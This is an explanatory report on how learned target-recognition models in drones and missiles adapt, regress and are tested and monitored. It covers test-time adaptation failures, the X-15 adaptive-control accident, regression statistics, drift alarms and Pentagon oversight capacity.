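*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way. A model processed 256 batches of pictures, degraded in six different ways, without a reset. Two kinds of degradation appeared twice, with 160 batches of other material in between. None of the three methods tested showed a sustained decline, and TENT's accuracy on noisy pictures rose from 74.4 percent the first time to 76.4 percent the second. Sójka and colleagues also tested TENT on pictures from the same family, but repeated the sequence 20 times, for a total of tens of thousands of batches. Its average accuracy was 20.1 percent, against 56.5 percent for the unadapted model. The two results are compatible if errors take longer than 256 batches to build up.

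The length of a test is therefore hard to choose. A teacher with $\beta = 0.9999$ did better than the frozen teacher over 20 repeats of the sequence but much worse over 100. A tester who stopped at 20 would have approved the wrong design. Resetting the weights before each launch would limit each run to one flight. An hour of flight at ten frames a second gives 36,000 frames, or about 560 batches of 64, far fewer than in the long experiments. A reusable drone that kept its learned weights between flights would have no such limit.

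Designers can also get some of the benefit without learning. Many image models rescale their internal signals using averages measured during training, and software can recompute those averages from the current batch of images. The weights stay the same and nothing carries over to the next batch, so errors can't accumulate. On the repeated ImageNet-C sequence, this raised accuracy from 18.0 to 31.4 percent with batches of 64, and to 26.9 percent with batches of 10. On another collection, which included drawings and paintings, it didn't help with the larger batches and made the model worse with the smaller ones.

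### Forgetting and collapse

A model that adapts to snow may get worse at recognising tanks in a desert. This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of something a model had learned when it learns something else. It happens because the same weights serve both purposes. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradients of the error on desert and snow pictures. After one small step on snow pictures, the error on desert pictures is approximately

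$$L_{\text{old}}(w - \eta g_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{old}}(w) - \eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

Learning about snow also helps in the desert if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, but if they point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the desert error rises. The learning step doesn't prevent this because it uses no desert pictures. Engineers who retrain a model at a base can mix old pictures with new ones. To do the same, a drone would have to carry old pictures, which would take up memory and which the enemy could recover from the wreck.

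Sójka and colleagues measured the effect as the share of pictures that the original model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. This share rose over the run in most of their experiments with a moving teacher and stayed about level with a frozen one.

In a more drastic failure, called model collapse, the model gives the same few answers to every input. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) studied it in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, using long streams of photographs in which one kind of degradation gradually fades into another. On one difficult stream, they tracked how often a model updated by a method called ETA used ten of the possible labels. The model gave varied answers at first, but it eventually stopped using all ten labels, even though pictures of those classes were still arriving.

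The table gives average accuracy in percent from both teams' experiments. The safeguard is the frozen teacher in Sójka's experiments and a partial reset of the weights in Lim's.

| Experiment | Stream of pictures | No adaptation | Adaptation | Adaptation with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sójka and colleagues | ImageNet-C, one pass | 18.0 | 27.3 | 28.8 |
| Same | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | 18.0 | 7.9 | 31.3 |
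| Lim and colleagues | Gradual changes, easy | 33.9 | 43.2 | 51.2 |
| Same | Gradual changes, medium | 16.9 | 19.0 | 41.9 |
| Same | Gradual changes, hard | 1.3 | 0.3 | 17.1 |

Adaptation without a safeguard improved performance on the easy stream but reduced it on the hard one, where the original model most needed improvement. The split between $d_n$ and $\epsilon_n$ would suggest this result, since a model that is nearly always wrong produces mostly wrong pseudo-labels.

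The simplest reset restores all the original weights at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 steps. It raised ETA's accuracy on the hard stream from 0.3 to 9.8 percent, but each reset erased the useful things the model had learned, and accuracy dropped sharply until the model relearned them. Lim and colleagues reset the model only when its answers became more concentrated on a few classes than in the recent past. Unless the problem was severe, they restored only the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to start.

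Without labels, though, software can't determine for certain whether the model has collapsed or its surroundings have changed. A working model on a drone above an armoured column should output "tank" again and again, as a collapsed model might. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm in their tests and could improve accuracy. But resetting a weapon's model in the middle of an attack would change which objects the tracker locks on to, and accuracy on photographs doesn't measure that effect.

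### Adaptive flight control

Flight control is an easier case for on-board learning because sensors can measure the error. Suppose a missile receives a steering command $r$, and a gyroscope measures its roll rate $x$. Engineers specify how an ideal missile would respond to the same command, and the flight computer calculates this ideal rate, $x_m$, during flight. The difference $e = x - x_m$ is the tracking error, which the computer can update many times a second without anyone labeling data.

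An adaptive controller uses this error to change its gains, the numbers that determine how strongly it reacts to a given motion. In a simplified version, the missile and the ideal model follow

$$\dot{x} = a x + u, \qquad \dot{x}_m = -a_m x_m + r$$

where $a$ is an unknown property of the missile, $a_m$ is a positive number chosen by the engineers, and $u$ is the effect of the fins. The controller sets $u = r - kx$ and adjusts the gain $k$ by the rule

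$$\dot{k} = \gamma\, e\, x$$

with $\gamma$ a positive constant. If the missile is rolling to the right faster than it should, $e$ and $x$ are both positive, so the gain rises and the fins resist the roll more strongly.

Engineers can prove that this rule is stable. With the ideal gain $k^* = a + a_m$, the missile would behave exactly like the model. Define

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\gamma}(k-k^*)^2$$

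which measures how far the missile is from ideal behaviour and the gain from its ideal value. Differentiating $V$ and substituting the equations above gives

$$\dot{V} = -a_m e^2$$

This is never positive, so $V$ can't grow. The tracking error and the gain therefore stay bounded, and if the steering commands are bounded too, the error shrinks towards zero. The proof doesn't require knowing $a$.

It assumes that $a$ stays constant, that the equation has the right form, that the gyroscope reads correctly and that the fins deliver whatever the controller commands. Real fins have a maximum angle and a maximum speed. Once a fin reaches its limit, a higher gain can't produce more force, but the simple rule may keep raising the gain because the error persists.

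*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes a modern controller that allows for this. The controller calculates how much of the error comes from a control surface having reached its limit and adapts only to the rest. The stability proof again has conditions. The designers have to know the limits of the control surfaces and the direction in which each one acts, and the analysis uses simplified equations that hold near the planned flight path. There is no equivalent proof for the photograph classifiers above, because their error signal depends on the model's own answers.

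### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered American research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. Of the three built, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive control system, the MH-96. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) called it the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

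The MH-96 used a cruder rule than the one above. An aircraft's control surfaces have less effect in thin air, so a gain that works at high altitude may be far too high lower down. The designers wanted the gain as high as possible without making the aircraft unstable. The system monitored its control signal for oscillations at about half a cycle per second, where instability was likely to show. It lowered the gain if the oscillations exceeded a set threshold and raised it otherwise. According to Dydek and colleagues, pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with conventional control systems, and its advantage was clearest during re-entry.

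According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the aircraft's 65th and last flight was a minute past launch, at about 90,000 feet, when an experiment in a wingtip pod began arcing electrically. This disturbed the aircraft's power supply for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, Adams reported that he had lost the automatic damping of pitch and roll, and the aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight. Ground controllers kept telling him that he was looking good. After peaking at roughly 80 kilometres, the aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

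The spin lasted about half a minute and ended in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth across their full range at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the structural loads from these oscillations.

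Adaptation was only one of several causes. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum. Barshi and colleagues list this as a contributing factor, along with a design that let a control-system fault interfere with the pilot's own control. But the arcing started the sequence, and nobody had required tests of the experiment's equipment under flight conditions. Adams was also using an instrument that could display two kinds of information. The evidence suggests that he misread it, and that he forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he changed to manual control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces the loss to electrical, control and instrument failures that affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions.

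Dydek and colleagues make the stronger claim that with a modern controller like theirs, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. They built a computer model of the aircraft and represented the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft lost control under the MH-96 but completed the flight under their controller. One simulated failure is weak evidence for their conclusion. They had no flight recordings from the accident, the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, although the real one did, and their controller was built to handle this kind of partial loss of control effectiveness. A better adaptive rule might well have prevented the final oscillation, but it could not have corrected Adams's instruments or the reassurances from the ground.

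Engineers stayed interested in the idea after the accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that parts of an adaptive control system planned for the Space Launch System, the agency's large rocket, trace back to the X-15's design.

### A Navy framework for checking a learning system

A separate system could monitor a perception model that learns in use and decide when to accept what it has learned. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues designed such a system at a US Navy aviation laboratory in Lakehurst (*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, 2023). They intended it for software that would track activity on aircraft carrier decks, not for a weapon, but a weapon that learned would need much the same checks.

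The framework has monitoring, retraining and certification parts. The monitor can't measure accuracy directly because live pictures have no labels, so it relies on indirect signs, such as how confident the classifiers are and how well an autoencoder, a model trained to compress and rebuild pictures, reproduces the camera's pictures. An autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar pictures worse than familiar ones. The monitor also runs the classifiers on a stored set of labelled pictures to detect forgetting. When results fall below requirements, the monitor can alert people, start retraining or shut the system down.

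The retraining part sorts uncertain pictures into groups that may become new classes and adds confidently classified ones to the training data. Each classifier has two sets of weights, a reserved set and an active set that keeps learning. The active set can replace the reserved set only if the active set meets the safety and performance standards and, normally, the reserved set has failed them. A setting determines whether a human supervisor must also approve the replacement. A predictor generates pictures that the system is likely to encounter, and a certifier uses them to estimate how long the system will keep meeting its requirements.

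Goodman and colleagues tested the framework on small grey pictures of handwritten digits, which they rotated to imitate changing conditions. Without retraining, a classifier trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees was 100 percent accurate at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 percent accurate at 90 to 120 degrees. They then trained the full system on rotations of up to 20 degrees and turned the incoming digits further at each step, averaging the results of three runs. Retraining made no significant difference when the digits changed quickly, but when they changed slowly, retraining with fast replacement of old data kept accuracy higher for longer. Without retraining, or with slow replacement, the system's confidence fell, and the monitor raised an alarm at 50 to 60 degrees.

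The boundary between "quickly" and "slowly" is unclear. The quick trials rotated the digits by 10 degrees per step and the slow ones by 5 to 20, so the results don't establish what rate of change the framework can handle. Confidence and accuracy did tend to fall together, which is useful, but the trials used steadily rotating digits rather than inputs designed to deceive the model. A well-made decoy could produce a confident wrong answer, which the retraining part would then add to its data as correct.

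The experiment did not test the predictor or the certifier. Goodman and colleagues write that their prototype can "monitor, adapt, and certify", but they list prediction and certification among subjects for future experiments. For a weapon, certification would have to replace a test before launch. It is also the hardest part, because an estimate of future performance depends on how well the generated pictures match what the enemy does next.

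### Whether any fielded weapon learns this way

No government or manufacturer appears to have publicly confirmed that any fielded weapon changes the weights of its own target recogniser while in use. Project AMMO and the companies on Ukraine's data platforms train their models away from the vehicles that use them, and it is unclear from the claims about the Russian V2U drone whether its weights change in flight. Manufacturers' descriptions are of little help because a product that they say "learns" or "adapts" may only receive regular updates or follow a moving target with a frozen model.

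There are practical reasons to expect such weapons to be rare. A loitering munition flies once, so it has little time to benefit from what it learns. Learning also needs more memory and computing power than recognition does. The compressed models that run on cheap chips are especially hard to adjust. If a weight can take 256 values between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart. A learning step of 0.0001 then rounds to no change, so the weapon would also have to carry a more precise copy of the weights. A reusable drone or an underwater vehicle on a long mission has more to gain from learning and more room for the hardware.

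The lack of a documented case doesn't rule out a secret programme. A force that had such a weapon would have good reason to hide it, because an enemy who knew about it could try to mislead it, and some governments want to ban self-learning weapons altogether.

Captured weapons might provide better evidence than official statements. Investigators who recovered two drones with the same software version and the same type of chip could compare the weights of their models. A difference would suggest that at least one model had learned in use, especially if the investigators also found the code needed for training. Identical weights would be harder to interpret, because a drone may keep its changes only in memory that is erased when the power goes off.

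## Checking a new version: regressions, test samples and monitoring

As far as public evidence shows, engineers train changed models away from the weapons, which receive them as files. Testers can therefore run a new version before its first mission and compare it with the old one. Comparing only average scores can mislead them.

### Better on average, worse on some pictures

Suppose testers run both versions on the same 1,000 labelled images. The old version gets 920 right. The new one gets 30 of those wrong but gets 50 of the old version's 80 errors right, so it scores 920 − 30 + 50 = 940.

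| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 890 | 30 | 920 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The 30 lost images are regressions, cases the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. The regression rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3 percent. (Dividing by the 920 images that could have regressed gives 3.3 percent, so it is worth asking which figure a supplier means.)

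The importance of the regressions depends on what the pictures show. If they are 30 blurry tanks scattered through the collection, the new version is probably better. But suppose the collection includes 40 ambulances, the old version recognised 38 of them as something other than a tank, and all 30 regressions are ambulances. The new version now gets 8 of the 40 right, and its average is still 94 percent. If one regression does $c$ times as much harm as one fix does good, the new version is an improvement only when $30c < 50$, or $c$ is below about 1.7. Few people would consider mistaking an ambulance for a tank to be less than 1.7 times as harmful as missing a tank.

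The two-point gain is also uncertain because it rests on only 80 images, of which 50 changed from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 3 percent of the time. The true gain could be anywhere from a quarter of a point to nearly four points.

Regressions are normal in machine learning. Retraining adjusts weights that many kinds of picture share, and even two models trained on the same data usually make somewhat different mistakes if their training starts from different random numbers. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) measured regressions on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. When they replaced one standard classifier with a larger one, overall error fell by about six percentage points, but the larger model misclassified some photographs that the smaller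 one had classified correctly, roughly 4 percent of the total.

Engineers can reduce regressions by making them expensive during training. Let $L_i$ be the new model's error on training picture $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the old version got that picture right and 0 if it didn't. The computer then minimises

$$\sum_i (1 + \lambda c_i)\, L_i$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. As $\lambda$ grows, training puts more weight on keeping the old model's successes and less on gaining new ones, so the new model's average score may be lower. The method also protects only the kinds of picture that are in the training data, so if the data contains no ambulances, increasing $\lambda$ does not protect performance on them.

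### What operators expect from a model

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed a training penalty of this kind in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* because they worried that an update could make users' knowledge of a model wrong. Someone who works with a recogniser for a month learns where it tends to fail, and after an update it may fail in different places.

Bansal and colleagues tested how updating an AI affects the performance of people working with it. Online workers judged whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective. An AI gave a recommendation each time, and the workers could learn from experience which kinds of object it got wrong. Partway through, some workers received an updated AI whose accuracy had risen from 80 to 85 percent. The teams of worker and AI did better if the update was compatible, meaning that it made mistakes only on the kinds of object where workers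 already distrusted the AI. When it made mistakes on other kinds, the teams did worse than before, even though the AI was more accurate. The researchers also retrained models on three real prediction tasks (reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital) and found that standard training did not produce compatible updates.

To see why, suppose an ideal operator knows exactly which 80 of the 1,000 images the old version gets wrong. He checks those by eye and trusts the model on the rest, so together they make no mistakes. After the update he still checks the same 80 and catches the 30 that the new version also gets wrong. But he trusts the model on the other 920, so he misses all 30 regressions. The team now makes 30 errors, even though the update reduced the model's own errors from 80 to 60.

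Real operators don't know a model that well, and supervising a drone under jamming is very different from clicking through pictures of an assembly line. The experiment is most relevant to semi-autonomous weapons, in which a person approves each target. But a commander who launches autonomous weapons also relies on expectations about how they perform, for example that they do badly at dusk and should fly at noon. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026) that human control of a military AI system requires a robust understanding of its operating boundaries, which comes from development, testing and training. If the model is updated weekly, those boundaries can change every week. Release notes with examples of the regressions would help if troops had time to read them.

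### How many trials a clean record needs

Testers also have to estimate how often the new version fails in absolute terms. Say a failure is an attack on the wrong kind of object, and the requirement is fewer than one failure in 1,000 engagements. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a clean record 5 percent of the time solves

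$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 trials without a failure, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. To get that bound down to 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 clean trials. If a new version came out every week and testers started from scratch each time, they would need 52 × 3,000 = 156,000 trials a year. A range that ran 100 trials a day would need a month to test each version, and in the earlier example with the tyre-covered tanks, a month's delay meant 900 extra missed tanks.

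The figure of 3,000 trials is a best case, partly because it assumes no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need over 4,700 trials. Even an acceptable version will often fail at least once. A model that fails once in 3,000 engagements fails a third as often as the requirement allows, yet it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance, a model would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

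The trials are rarely independent either. If testers use 20 frames of each tank, the frames tend to succeed or fail together. Let $m$ be the number of frames per tank and $\rho$ the correlation between their results. The number of independent trials that the set is worth is then roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.5$, 3,000 frames give about as much information as 286 independent trials, so a test with no failures supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

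The bound applies to the mixture of conditions in the test, not to each condition. If 40 of the 3,000 trials involve ambulances and none fails, testers can conclude only that the failure rate for ambulances is below about 7 percent. They would need 60,000 trials per version to get the 1-in-1,000 assurance for each of 20 kinds of object.

Frequent releases also create more chances for a version to pass the test by luck. A version whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 passes 5 percent of the time, so if a supplier submitted 52 such versions in a year, two or three would probably pass.

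### When old test results still count

Testers arguably don't need to test every version from scratch, because most weekly versions differ only slightly from the one before, which they already know a lot about.

The quickest check is a regression suite, a fixed collection of recorded cases with known answers, including every failure anyone has found. A computer can run a new version through it in minutes. Directive 3000.09 calls for regression tests after software changes. But engineers see the results and correct their model until it passes, so after a year of weekly releases a good score partly reflects how they have fitted the model to the suite. The suite also contains only disguises that have already been seen. Testers can keep some cases secret from the engineers and replace them regularly, although this means labelling new pictures.

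Simulators can run millions of trials. A million runs without a failure bound the simulated failure rate at 3 in a million, but if the simulated camouflage netting is too tidy, that bound is a poor guide to failures with real netting in a wood. Testers therefore need some live trials to check whether the simulator predicts their results, and they need to repeat the check when the enemy does something new. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon's test policies were not fully consistent with leading practices and made 13 recommendations. Those practices include iterative testing and "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of a particular system that engineers keep updated to match the real one.

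Running both versions on the same recordings saves labelling as well. On a yes-or-no question such as "tank or not", two versions that disagree can't both be right. In the example they disagree on 80 of the 1,000 images, and labelling those 80 is enough to find the 50 fixes and the 30 regressions. On the other 920 they are right together or wrong together. The new error rate follows from the old one:

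$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + r - g$$

where $r$ is the regression rate and $g$ the rate of fixes. Here it is 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.06. The shortcut measures the change and takes $R_{\text{old}}$ on trust. If the old version's error has crept up to 20 percent since its last full test, the new version's will be about 18 percent. The 30 images that both versions get wrong also stay hidden.

Testers can also carry trials over at a discount. Suppose they decide that each clean trial of the previous version is worth $a$ trials of the new one, and they run $m$ fresh trials a week. The evidence behind version $t$ is then

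$$n_t = m + a\,n_{t-1}$$

Suppose each weekly update reduces the weight of earlier trials to $a = 0.8$ of its previous value. If the first version passed 3,000 trials, 600 fresh trials a week keep the weighted total at 3,000, and the number of trials needed in a year falls from 156,000 to 33,600. This saving depends on $a$, which no experiment measures directly. If $a$ is actually 0.4, the weighted total falls towards 1,000 and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 3 in 1,000, three times the allowed rate, while the reported bound remains 1 in 1,000.

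Test results from the old version apply to the new one only if the new version behaves like the old one wherever testers don't retest it. The conditions must still resemble those of the old trials, and any changes to the camera, the chip, the tracker or its thresholds must not affect the results. The old recordings must also stay out of the new training data, because otherwise the model may have memorised them.

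The first assumption is hardest to defend for a learned model, because a reviewer can't tell from the weights where behaviour changed. Replaying recordings helps, but it misses effects that build up in flight. If the new version produces a slightly different score, the drone may turn a little earlier, and from then on its camera captures images that no recording contains. Closed-loop simulation, in which the model's outputs steer a simulated drone, catches some of these effects.

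Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that a case for fielding a system needs a claim, evidence, and an argument for why evidence from the test supports a claim about the system in use. They reviewed 240 testing practices and found that the argument is the weakest part for AI agents, which keep memories and choose their own tools. They exclude classical machine learning, so their findings don't transfer directly to a target recogniser, but their remedy seems to. They want evidence to have expiry conditions and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. For a recogniser, test results might expire when the force fits a new camera, when a unit moves from forest to steppe, or after ten updates without a full test.

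The Pentagon's thinking is similar but less specific. Kapusta and colleagues treat retraining as a common form of modification and want a reassessment at regular intervals and after "major system changes". They let each programme decide how often to reassess and which changes count as major.

### Watching a model in service

Even a well-tested model faces changing conditions after release. GAO wrote in 2022 that a deployed AI capability needs continuous monitoring in case new data harm its performance (HS Today, *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*). True labels are scarce in the field, so monitoring software usually starts by comparing statistics of the incoming data with those of the training data, such as image brightness, object size, or the share of frames on which the model is unsure.

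A single odd day means little, because fog can produce one. A cumulative-sum alarm looks for small deviations that persist. Let $x_t$ be the day's reading, measured in standard deviations above its normal level. The software keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$, often 0.5, is subtracted every day, so ordinary fluctuations drain away. If the total is 0 and the next four readings are 0.2, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6, it goes to 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. None of those readings would look alarming by itself.

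Raising the threshold $h$ reduces false alarms but delays detection. The figures below use a standard approximation with $k = 0.5$ and assume that readings are normally distributed and independent from day to day. The third column is for a force that monitors 100 such statistics, for example ten measurements in each of ten sectors.

| Threshold $h$ | Average days between false alarms, one statistic | Same, 100 statistics | Average days to notice a shift of one standard deviation |
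|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 4 | 338 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 938 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 8 | about 19,000 | 191 | 16 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer but doubles the delay. In the tyre example, the extra eight days of delay mean 240 more missed tanks. With 100 statistics and a threshold of 3, there would be a false alarm nearly every day, and people would soon stop investigating the alarms. Large changes are easier to detect, and a shift of two standard deviations sets off the alarm at $h = 5$ in about four days. Weather lasts for days, so real readings are not independent, and false alarms will come more often than the table shows.

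Like the drift monitor on Project AMMO, such an alarm shows only that the inputs have changed, and it can miss changes that matter. For example, netting on the few vehicles in view may barely change the statistics of whole pictures. To learn whether the model's answers have got worse, someone has to determine the right answers for at least some pictures.

Random sampling is the least biased way to choose test frames, but when targets are rare, most of the frames people check are empty. If one frame in 200 shows a tank, they have to look through about 2,000 frames to find ten tanks. Even with 100 tanks, an estimate of 90 percent accuracy has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a fall to 85 percent could go unnoticed. Checking only the frames in which the model reported a tank is quicker and reveals false alarms, but not missed tanks.

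A second sensor can help estimate how many targets the model misses. If thermal cameras find 80 tanks and the visual model finds 60 of them, the model's detection rate is probably about 75 percent. This assumes that tanks hidden from one sensor are no more likely than other tanks to be hidden from the second. If some tanks are in barns, both sensors miss them, and the true rate is lower than the estimate.

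### Releasing a version in stages and going back

Software companies usually release a new version in stages, and a force can do the same. The first stage is often a shadow run, in which the new version processes the same pictures as the old one and logs its answers, but the old version still controls the weapon. Running two models at once may be too much for a cheap chip, so engineers may have to record flights by reconnaissance drones and run the new version on the recordings at the base. A shadow run puts no target at risk, but it can't reveal problems that arise only when the new version steers.

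Next the force loads the new version onto a small share of its drones. Suppose it flies 2,000 drones a day, and the new version has a fault that spoils one flight in 100. A full release would spoil about 20 flights a day, while a release to 5 percent of the drones would spoil about one. After three days and 300 flights with the new version, there is a 95 percent chance that the fault has spoiled at least one flight (the 3/n rule in reverse). By then it would have spoiled about three flights, compared with 60 under a full release.

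If the update was meant to restore the recognition of tyre-covered tanks, waiting means that the other 95 percent of the drones keep missing them for those three days, causing about 85 extra misses. That is too many to accept in order to check for a fault that makes drones miss tanks, but most commanders would presumably wait to check for one that makes them attack ambulances.

A staged rollout also works only if someone can tell when a flight has gone wrong. This is harder for a military force than for a web company, which sees within minutes that customers can't pay. A loitering munition that dived on the wrong truck may leave no record except the last frames it transmitted. The force can give the new version first to drones whose operators confirm each target, and count how often the operators reject one. It should also choose the first drones more or less at random within each sector,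 because if they are all in a quiet part of the front, a good result may only reflect easier conditions. During the rollout, some drones run the old version while others run the new one, which can cause problems when they share information.

If the new version turns out badly, the force needs to return to an earlier one. The old file still exists and has passed its tests, but the rest of the weapon may have changed since then. If engineers raised the tracker's lock-on threshold because the new model gives higher scores, they have to lower it again when they restore the old model, or the weapon will miss targets that it used to track. Kapusta and colleagues ask programmes to control modifications, configurations and versions together, so that only correct combinations are in use across deployments. If several thousand drones are stored in crates, each one also has to be plugged in again to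 load the old version.

The old version may no longer be good enough either, because conditions may have changed since it worked well. If a force withdraws a faulty update meant to help a model recognise tanks covered in tyres, it goes back to a model that can't recognise them. Allowing old versions also creates a security risk, because an enemy or a careless technician could load a properly signed file with a known weakness. Designers often block old software for this reason, and then need a controlled exception for emergencies.

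### Who does the checking at the Pentagon

Checking new versions takes people and a clear division of duties. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) examines how the Pentagon applies its policy on responsible AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. The officer's Responsible AI Division must build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and also remove regulatory barriers to speed up adoption. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and the cases GAO examined included automatic target recognition.

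Three of the ten officials GAO surveyed were unsure about monitoring. The other seven said that someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Six offices had identified operational risks. Four officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, which include real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in an NPR article republished by KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo and not from a department instruction, although the department has signalled that its offices should implement them.

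GAO asked ten organisations about one project each and warned that the results can't show how common the problems are. The answers also date from summer 2025, so some of the three may have settled the matter since. Still, engineers need to design the monitoring for a weapon's recogniser early, because they have to decide before production what the weapon will record and transmit.

Few specialists are available to help. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill more during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished, Military Times reported. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and give its responsible-AI council a charter, but by 22 October it had done neither, GAO told NPR. Defense Secretary Pete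 Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Slow updates are a real problem, as the tank arithmetic shows, but monitoring adds little delay and can show sooner that an update is necessary.

Independent testing has shrunk more sharply. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether major weapons work under realistic conditions before troops depend on them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, which lost about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a separate GAO audit, conducted from January to June 2026. In February the office's oversight list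 included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a fast-track acquisition route, even though the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of them.

GAO is concerned that weapons may now reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, though its audit doesn't trace a failed weapon to the cuts. The numbers also don't show how many of the programmes missing from the list use learned models. The services run most tests themselves and can still check a new version, but they get less scrutiny from an outside office that might ask why 600 trials were enough this week, or where the 0.8 came from.

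Outsiders will find it harder to see the consequences. By August 2026 the office had removed its annual reports from public view, including ones that had been online for years, and readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is plausible for a machine-learning model that recognises targets, because adversaries could learn from its published failures how to disguise them, but the restriction covers reports on every kind of weapon. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) keeps archived copies of the older reports.

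## Why a fleet of changing models is hard to predict

Testers who compare a new recogniser with the old one learn how a single weapon will change, but in combat weapons work together. A reconnaissance drone passes a target to a loitering munition, or a second drone checks what the first one found, and each may carry a model that a different supplier updates on a different schedule. Updating one can change how well the others perform, even though their own software hasn't changed. The enemy's equipment changes too. McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, a paper from two US Army organisations, expect "rapid technology fielding and in-field learning by both friendly and enemy forces".

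### Other weapons as part of the environment

Researchers who study several learning programs in one setting usually describe it as a stochastic game. Each program, or agent, observes a state $s$ and picks an action according to its policy $\pi_i$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A transition function $T$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$ from the current state and everyone's actions. Agent $i$ controls only its own action $a_i$, so the consequences it experiences are an average over what the others do:

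$$T_i^{(t)}(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}^{(t)}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $\pi_{-i}^{(t)}$ for their policies at time $t$. The function $T$, which covers terrain, weather and mechanics, does not depend on $t$. But when another agent's policy changes, $T_i$ usually changes too. Agent $i$ then faces a non-stationary environment, in which past observations become less useful for predicting the future.

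Suppose a reconnaissance drone has spotted something that may be a tank. It can report the object to a partner drone or circle back for a second look. Circling settles whether the object is a tank half the time. The partner responds to 80 percent of reports and settles the question in 90 percent of those cases. Reporting therefore succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is better than circling. Then the partner's supplier installs a new version that ignores reports with low scores, and the partner responds to only 40 percent. Reporting now succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so circling is better. A reconnaissance drone with a frozen model keeps reporting, so its success rate halves.

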